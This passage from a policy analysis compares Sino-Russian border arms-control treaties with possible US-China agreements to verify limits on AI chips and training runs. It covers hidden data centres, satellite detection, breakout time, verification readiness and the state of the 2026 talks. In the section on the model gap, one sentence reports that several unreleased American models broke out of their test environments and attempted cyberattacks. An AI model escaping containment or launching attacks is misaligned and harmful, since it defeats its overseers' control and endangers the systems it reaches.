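How serious this is depends on the purpose of the agreement. If the aim is to stop one country from getting far ahead of the other, 5,000 hidden chips matter little, since they would need nearly five years to match one 90-day run on the full 100,000. The border ceilings work the same way, since hiding 5 per cent of 3,810 tanks would add about 190, too few to decide a war between Russia and China. But if the aim is to prevent anyone from training a model above a dangerous level, it doesn't matter how many chips the other side has. The hidden chips would exceed the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations in six days, and the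 exempt site in a day and a half.

The hidden chips would also be difficult to find, because they would draw only about 5 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which a program searching satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. This was a single small study using open sources, so intelligence agencies may do better. But the sites in the test were not hidden, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out concealed facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

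The exempt site would draw about 20 megawatts and would probably be easy to spot by satellite. Its chips could be on the register and count towards a ceiling, as Russian tanks near Vladivostok do. The register would show how many chips there were but not whether they were training a forbidden model, so an exemption that only moderately weakens a limit on tanks could defeat a limit on training.

If inspectors could measure the work of the 100,000 declared chips only to within 5 per cent, a government could carry out the same 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations undetected every 90 days without hiding or exempting any chips. Baker and colleagues therefore think that external sensors suit agreements that can tolerate a small share of undeclared use.

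### Why a border zone has no equivalent

The central idea of the border agreements, a limit on military forces within 100 kilometres of the border, does not carry over to AI. A tank has to be near its target to do harm. If it is 500 kilometres away, its army has to move it by train, which gives the neighbour days of warning. This delay is the main military benefit of the zone.

A data centre in Sichuan or Texas can train a model for use anywhere, and its owner gains nothing by moving it closer to a rival, because distance delays computing by only a fraction of a second. Separate sites can also train one model together, as Rahman explains, so limiting the chips in one region would mostly change where companies build data centres.

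An AI agreement would therefore have to cover each country's whole territory, as well as chips that its companies own or rent abroad. China accepted the border agreements partly because inspectors would not see its main forces, whereas inspectors under an AI agreement would start with a country's best data centres.

An AI agreement could still aim to provide warning time, which is the purpose of the border zone. Scher and colleagues use "breakout" for the time between a government's decision to break the agreement and the completion of a forbidden model. Breakout is longer when a government has fewer chips. By the formula, 10,000 chips need ten times as long as 100,000 for the same run. The draft therefore allows limits on yearly chip production. They also considered destroying existing chips, which would lengthen breakout far more, but judged that the benefit did not clearly justify the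 loss of useful services.

### Copies and efficiency gains

Even a worldwide ceiling would weaken with time, for two reasons that do not apply to tanks.

The first is that a model, unlike a tank, can be copied. Cutting a tank's hull in two destroys it, but a developer can make any number of copies of a model's weights and run them on far fewer chips than it took to train the model. A ceiling on training therefore does not restrict a model that already exists. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more computation than their limit by mid-2025, many of them free to download. They accept that governments can no longer prevent the use of these models, and try only to prevent large improvements by limiting further training of old models to 10²³ operations.

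Copying also makes the effects of short violations permanent. The 1997 agreement allows a 35 per cent excess for 90 days while conscripts change over, which does little harm because the extra soldiers go home. A developer with 35,000 extra chips for 90 days could perform about 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations and keep the finished model after switching the chips off.

The second reason is efficiency. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds every year. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is thought to have cut the requirement by a factor of 7.2 alone.

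At the steady rate, developers could match the example 90-day run of 100,000 chips in the same time with 20,000 chips after about a year and a half, and with 5,000 after less than three years. After just over two years they would need fewer than 10,000 chips, and below about that size satellites can no longer reliably find data centres. By then, an agreement that kept its original chip limit would permit what it was meant to prevent, while lowering the limit would mean looking for sites that are much harder to find. The border negotiators did not face this problem, because the strength of a tank regiment does not triple each year.

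The proposed remedies are drastic or partial. Scher and colleagues would let their technical body lower the limits and would ban research that makes training more efficient. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) discusses how inspectors could enforce such a ban by reviewing training runs for new methods, but notes that this works only on monitored chips. Researchers in a secret data centre could find a better method and use it there. Baker and colleagues doubt that any fixed limit can hold indefinitely. They see verification as a way to keep track of the most advanced models and gain time to prepare defences before others can build equivalent ones.

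### Which checks work today

The proposed checks are at very different stages.

| Check | What it can establish | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips at declared sites | Number and location of declared chips | Usable now |
| Satellite search | Large undeclared data centres | Usable now above about 10 megawatts |
| Whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence | Any violation that enough people know about | Usable at short notice; reliability unclear |
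| Checks on exported chips | Location, user and use | About a year |
| Network recorders and power sensors | What known data centres compute | Research |
| Repeating parts of a declared run | Whether the declaration is true | Research |
| Confidential computing | Facts about a model without revealing it | On some chips now, but probably not secure against a government |
| New security features in chips | Use of each chip, from a distance | Two to five years of development, then installation |

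The checks that are ready mostly show where chips are, while those still in research mostly show what the chips are doing. The main exception is confidential computing, which chip makers already sell and which the British government's AI Security Institute has tried out with the AI company Anthropic. But Baker and colleagues report that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in such features from Intel and AMD in 2024 alone, and a government trying to cheat would have its own experts and full access to the chips. External devices avoid some of these weaknesses. Harack and colleagues think engineers could build and install them after as little as several months of concentrated work, but say the cost and difficulty of doing so on a large scale are unknown.

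Checks that rely on people may weaken. Baker and colleagues note that OpenAI named 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, any of whom might have reported a violation. As AI systems take over more of the engineering, fewer people will know what a data centre is doing.

Experts appear to disagree on whether governments could verify a limit on training today. Harack and colleagues say governments could not yet do so, but expect that they could after five years of serious effort. Scher and colleagues believe that their MIRI draft would be technically sufficient at once. Much of the disagreement comes from how much intrusion they assume. Harack and colleagues look for methods that governments could accept even for their most sensitive computing. The MIRI draft places inspectors permanently in the data centres and requires owners to switch off any chips whose use the inspectors cannot verify. Scher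 and Thiergart (2025) argue more generally in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that many of the ideal technical checks are not yet feasible, but that physical access can often replace them.

With current tools, two governments could therefore verify a ceiling on chips at declared sites through visits much like those on the Chinese border. To verify a ceiling on training, they would have to let each other's inspectors stay on site instead of leaving after a day.

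## Whether China and the United States meet the political conditions for an AI agreement

Inspectors could already count chips at declared data centres if Beijing and Washington let them in. But as of late 2026, few of the conditions that helped China accept inspection on its northern border hold between China and the United States. The table lists these conditions in the same order as before, starting with the one the border record supports best.

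| Condition on the border | China and the United States in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Inspection did not expose the forces on which China's security depended | Absent, because inspectors would begin with the best data centres |
| Both sides knew where the line ran | Absent, because the governments have no agreed definition of what to limit |
| The stronger side had already pulled back | Mostly absent; Washington loosened its chip controls in 2025 and tightened them in 2026 |
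| Obligations were equal | Undecided, because the talks have not reached limits |
| Outsiders, above all the United States, had no part in the rules | Impossible, because the United States would be the other side |
| China wanted to show an alternative to alliances | Present |
| China wanted help against separatism | Partly matched, because both governments worry about AI incidents that neither controls |

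The comparison with the Shanghai Five is original to this reference, and other writers on AI verification have looked to nuclear precedents. Amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, cites Project Vela, an American research programme on detecting nuclear tests, and the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured each other's test explosions. China took part in neither, so they are poor evidence of what Beijing would accept.

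### The gap in models and the gap in chips

The two countries are much closer in the quality of their models than in compute. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed models sold to the public. Epoch AI found, using its own index, that the leading open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January.

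Both figures may understate the American lead. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated comparison across 17 tests, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on tests with private ones, presumably because developers can train on the public questions. American companies also have stronger unreleased models. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) mentions several that broke out of their test environments and attempted cyberattacks. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too.

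Compute is harder to compare because neither government publishes a count of its chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) places about 75 per cent of the computing power in its data set in the United States and 15 per cent in China as of March 2025, but the data set covers only a tenth to a fifth of the world total. Anthropic, the American AI company, argues that democracies hold a substantial lead in compute and should keep it. In November 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said China was "probably many years behind" in making its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither Anthropic nor Bessent is neutral, since Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and Bessent was defending his government's export policy.

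That policy has changed direction twice in a year. In December 2025 President Trump allowed sales to China of Nvidia's H200, one generation behind the company's best chip. It remains the most advanced chip China may buy under licence. Bessent says few orders have come in, but AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* cites reports of Chinese orders for more than two million. Both could be right if Beijing discouraged companies from completing their purchases. Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American research institute, expected the Chinese government to make customers keep using Huawei's chips and buy foreign ones only to fill gaps.

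On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted sales of AI chips to third-party data centres in countries under an American arms embargo. It also began to require licences for five more countries (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the rules are also meant to stop Chinese customers from using American chips remotely.

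The relevant gap depends on what an agreement limits. Suppose the United States had five million AI chips and China had one million, roughly the ratio in the 2025 data.

| Limit | Effect on the United States | Effect on China |
|---|---|---|
| Both freeze their stocks | Keeps a lead of five to one | Stays behind for as long as the limit lasts |
| Equal ceiling of one million chips | Has to give up four million | Keeps what it has |
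| Equal ceiling of five million chips | Keeps what it has | May add four million |
| Equal cap on a single training run | Reaches the cap first and has to stop | Reaches the same cap later |

The cap on training depends least on the number of chips. By the formula used earlier, 500,000 chips would complete a run of 10²⁷ operations in about 58 days, and 100,000 chips would take about 290 days. Both countries could therefore train up to the cap but could not lawfully exceed it.

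### Whether either side would accept a limit

Goldstein and Salib argue that China will reject any deal that keeps it permanently in second place. They want Washington to use the threat of throttling China's AI progress to encourage a deal that slows both countries. A former State Department expert on arms control with Russia, writing for CFR, an American foreign policy institute, also favours pressure, alongside a narrow dialogue. He rates China's willingness to make and keep robust AI safety commitments as low.

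Chinese officials have made nuclear arms talks conditional on American cuts to a level similar to China's, which supports the prediction that China would refuse a fixed second place. The history of the border talks gives less support to the use of pressure. Soviet threats in 1969 led Beijing to negotiate, but those talks went on for nine years without settling anything. The talks that produced treaties began after Gorbachev had made concessions.

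Unequal sides can also exchange different things. On the border, Russia accepted a zone of equal depth that restricted its own army more than China's, while China accepted high ceilings and two closed Russian districts. In an AI agreement, the United States could offer access to chips, and China could offer inspections or limits. Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra told the US Senate in December 2025 that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the "most significant, controllable factor" in whether China could close the gap, and he urged the United States to keep its lead (Chhabra 2025). If he is right, access to chips is the most valuable thing Washington can offer and also what its security officials least want to give.

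*The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* suggests a compromise in which the United States would export chips of the same quality as China's own and so keep a fixed lead in compute. This might work as a sales policy, but as a treaty term it would face the objection that Goldstein and Salib describe, because it would make China's second place permanent.

China accepted inspection on the border while it was weaker in tanks, but the ceilings left it room to catch up, and it promised not to use that room in normal times. It seems unlikely to make a similar promise about chips while it is building a chip industry. China would therefore be more likely to accept a cap on training, or a limit with an early expiry date, than a freeze.

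The United States might refuse first. Bessent says American laboratories must keep their technological lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. An equal ceiling high enough to spare American companies would let China erase that lead, and a low one would require the United States to switch off most of its chips. Russia faced a milder version of this choice in 1997 and could accept a high ceiling because it did not expect China to reach it.

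### What a chip register would reveal

A register of Chinese data centres would also show the United States how well its export controls were working. If it listed the type and serial numbers of the chips in every large group, American officials could see which restricted chips had reached China, trace the dealers who supplied them and close those supply routes. They could also learn where Chinese chips fell short.

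The duty of secrecy in the 1997 Moscow Agreement would not help, because it stops a government from passing on the other side's data but not from using it. Russia could do little with the address of a Chinese regiment, but China could lose part of its chip supply if it gave the United States the same kind of information about its chips.

Beijing would therefore probably want relief from export controls, or at least an amnesty for chips already in the country, before it handed over a register, but Washington would want to see the register before it gave any relief. The border negotiators did not have this problem, because most of the Soviet cuts came before the exchange of data.

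American companies would have their own objections to inspections. According to Chhabra, Anthropic denies its models to any company in the world that is majority-owned by Chinese entities. It would be unlikely to welcome Chinese inspectors into the buildings where it trains those models.

### No withdrawal to build on

Gorbachev's troop cuts persuaded Beijing partly because a hostile government would have been unlikely to make them. The nearest American equivalent is Trump's decision in December 2025 to sell H200 chips to China. Carnegie noted that Trump appeared to get nothing for it, and had already won a trade truce from the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in October without offering any chips. Jake Sullivan, a former national security adviser, called the decision "nuts". Getting nothing in return does not by itself make the decision different from Gorbachev's cuts, which he also announced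 without waiting for China to match them.

The sale was also a weaker signal because the United States kept its best chips for itself and its allies, so it gave up less. It can stop issuing licences much faster than the Soviet Union could have rebuilt 12 divisions, although chips already in China will stay there. The new restrictions of November 2026 came three days before Trump and Xi met and gave Beijing little reason to expect the earlier opening to last.

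A slowdown by American developers would be a closer match. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for one in September 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that safety work needed time to catch up (Amodei 2026). The leaders of OpenAI and xAI made similar calls within days. If American companies visibly slowed down first, that would give Beijing better evidence of restraint than any communiqué could.

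Amodei's later essay proposes, among other rules, that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. American developers would take a real risk by waiting if Chinese ones did not, because one such delay could use up most of a three-month lead. The larger American stock of chips would offset some of this loss. But a company cannot promise that its government will keep to the same course, and the Soviet cuts mattered because a head of state ordered them.

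China may also expect progress on other disputes first, as it did with the three obstacles it named to Moscow in 1982. With Washington, the obvious disputes would include export controls and Taiwan. When the presidents met in November 2026, Xi urged the United States to "keep doing the right thing" on Taiwan, and Trump said that his country does not support Taiwanese independence, according to Xiong (2026), in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, a report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

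### The talks from Lima to Shenzhen

Chinese and American leaders have discussed AI more often in 2026 than in any earlier year. The first entry in the table comes from China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), and most of the later entries come from Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

| Date and place | Leaders | Result for AI |
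|---|---|---|
| November 2024, Lima | Joe Biden and Xi | Statement that a human, not AI, must control the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| October 2025, South Korea | Trump and Xi | Trade truce, without American chips |
| May 2026, Beijing | Trump and Xi | AI on the agenda; the main results concerned trade |
| September 2026, Washington | Trump and Xi | AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents |
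| November 2026, Shenzhen | Trump and Xi | By the American account, human involvement in military decisions that use AI |
| December 2026, Miami | Trump and Xi | Meeting planned at the G20 summit |

China and the United States have so far treated AI as China treats nuclear weapons, by making declarations that nobody can check. No outsider can see whether an officer has really weighed a computer's advice before giving an order, so the statements from Lima and Shenzhen are as hard to check as the 1994 promise by China and Russia to stop aiming nuclear missiles at each other.

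The two governments even describe the Shenzhen result differently. Bessent said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. Xinhua's report mentions no such agreement. In it, Xi calls on both countries to guard against AI's security risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", which is a much broader aim.

The September summit produced a similar mismatch. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House had announced that both sides would now call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Xinhua used "artificial intelligence" throughout *Urgent* (2026), published the same day. The name matters little by itself, but a treaty limiting the technology would have to define it, and the two governments have not yet agreed on what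 to call it.

The channel for incidents has no agreed threshold either. Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would have to report. By 17 November, nobody had announced who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The 1996 Shanghai Agreement, by contrast, set its thresholds in numbers of people and tanks, so officers could apply them without deciding how serious an exercise was.

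The dialogue may still grow into something firmer. Bessent expected the next round, due in November, to cover the sharing of testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If experts from both countries tested models the same way, they could at least compare results. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the September summit, but said analysts valued the new working groups because they could keep disputes from escalating.

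By the standard of the border talks, this is an early stage. China and the Soviet Union began regular consultations in 1982 and agreed on guiding principles in 1990. China and Russia held a first trial inspection in 1999. Getting from principles to that inspection took more than nine years. If the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling by two-thirds a year, it will fall about 59,000-fold in ten years, so a limit on computation negotiated at the same pace would be out of date long before the first inspection.

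### Positions on verification

The Chinese government says it wants to talk to the United States about AI. It called their AI dialogue an "important pathway" (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026), and Xi promoted cooperation again just before the Shenzhen meeting (Stan, *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*, 2026). Chinese media described the talks before the September summit as "candid, in-depth and constructive", and China Daily placed them within wider consultations on trade (*Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). But Xinhua's reports of the September and November summits mention no inspections, exchange of data or limits on AI.

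In September 2024, the Chinese computer scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin joined Yoshua Bengio and other Western researchers in signing a statement in Venice. It called for research into how states could verify safety claims made by developers and possibly by other states. Their signatures show that the idea has respected supporters in China, but they do not commit the Chinese government. Research on verification is also much easier to support than foreign inspections of Chinese data centres.

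Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, an opinion piece from May 2026, reports a less encouraging remark. Its author, Mark Beall, told a counterpart in Beijing that the United States and the Soviet Union had needed more than a decade after the Cuban missile crisis to build nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied that this "did not end well for the Soviet Union". This is one anonymous comment, reported second-hand. But if the view is common, American negotiators would do better to cite the border agreements, which the Chinese foreign minister has called a success, than the Cold War treaties.

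In the United States, several organisations want to use the new dialogue to prepare limits on AI. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) suggests that the two governments first define urgent safety concerns and share research. IFP, another American think tank, recommends joint guidelines for AI systems that speed up AI research, along with preparations for verification. It cites a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 AI company employees asked the US government to build the capacity to slow such research through international coordination.

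*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) calls for American laws that provide for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside the laboratories and a government power to block dangerous training. These rules would not bind China, but they would help with a later agreement by getting American companies used to evaluators on site and teaching the government what such visits reveal. Russian officers came to the border inspections with similar practice from the European arms treaty.

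Congress may take up rules of this kind after the Democrats gain control of both chambers in January 2027, although Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects a cool response from the White House. A formal treaty with China would be much harder to pass, because it needs two-thirds of the Senate. A president could sign an executive agreement instead, but a successor could drop it. Beijing would have to weigh that risk, as it did when it worried about who would govern Russia after Yeltsin.

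### A regional or global setting

China presents itself as a supporter of worldwide AI governance. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, which China wants to host in Shanghai. Li presented it as a way to coordinate rules and spread the technology to more countries, not to carry out inspections. In September the leaders of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation declared at Tianjin that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI. The declaration is consistent with China's complaint about export controls, but it does not oblige any member to open a data centre to inspectors.

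Beijing would probably find it easy to sign an AI agreement within the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, because China would be the strongest member in AI and could largely set the terms. But the agreement would achieve little, since the United States is not a member and China would be accepting checks from governments whose AI industries it has no reason to fear. A regional approach worked for the border agreements because Russia, the neighbour that worried China, was a party to them.

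The United Nations offers a more useful possibility. On 23 November 2026, UN secretary-general António Guterres called for countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, 2026, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). China already admits international inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention. It might accept an inspector from a neutral country, employed by an international body, more readily than an American official, who would also be looking for smuggled chips.

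The United States objects to this route. At a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, Trump rejected global regulation that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). The United States is therefore least likely to accept the global setting, which might suit China best.

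Smaller groups have not solved this problem. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but the call sets no deadlines or common limits. According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (The Next Web, 2026), neither China nor the United States had joined. OpenAI and Anthropic signed, so American companies have accepted a commitment that their government has not.

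Whether an agreement is regional or worldwide probably matters less than its terms, since China has accepted inspection both on its border and under a worldwide convention. A neutral inspectorate could make an AI agreement easier to sign, but it would better protect information about Chinese chips only if its staff did not share what they learned with the United States.

### Whether several states could act as one side

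The United States could form its own equivalent of the Joint Party with the countries that make chips or host American-owned data centres. The new export rules are already meant to control chips in third countries, and a joint side could cover those chips by agreement. Its members could also pool their inspectors. IFP wants countries with national AI institutes to build technical capacity for verification together.

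The border model would appeal to China because the United States, Japan and several European countries would have to share a single ceiling. If each had a ceiling equal to China's, their combined limit would be several times as high. American officials would probably resist sharing one, since every chip in an allied country would reduce the allowance left for American companies.

The group would also be harder to hold together than the Joint Party. The four former Soviet states had inherited the same border, files and army deployments, and all wanted to finish the same negotiation. American allies, by contrast, compete with one another for data centres, and some would want to sell chips to China. Beijing might also see the group as an alliance directed against it, and its "new security concept" rejects such alliances. It did not object to the Joint Party on those grounds, because the members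 bordered China and had no quarrel with it once the border was mostly settled.

Taiwan would be the most difficult case, because a register that left out TSMC's factories would miss most new chips where they are made. But China regards Taiwan as part of its territory and would not sign a treaty with it as a member of the other side. The United States might have to bind TSMC indirectly, through export rules that already apply to foreign chips made with American technology.
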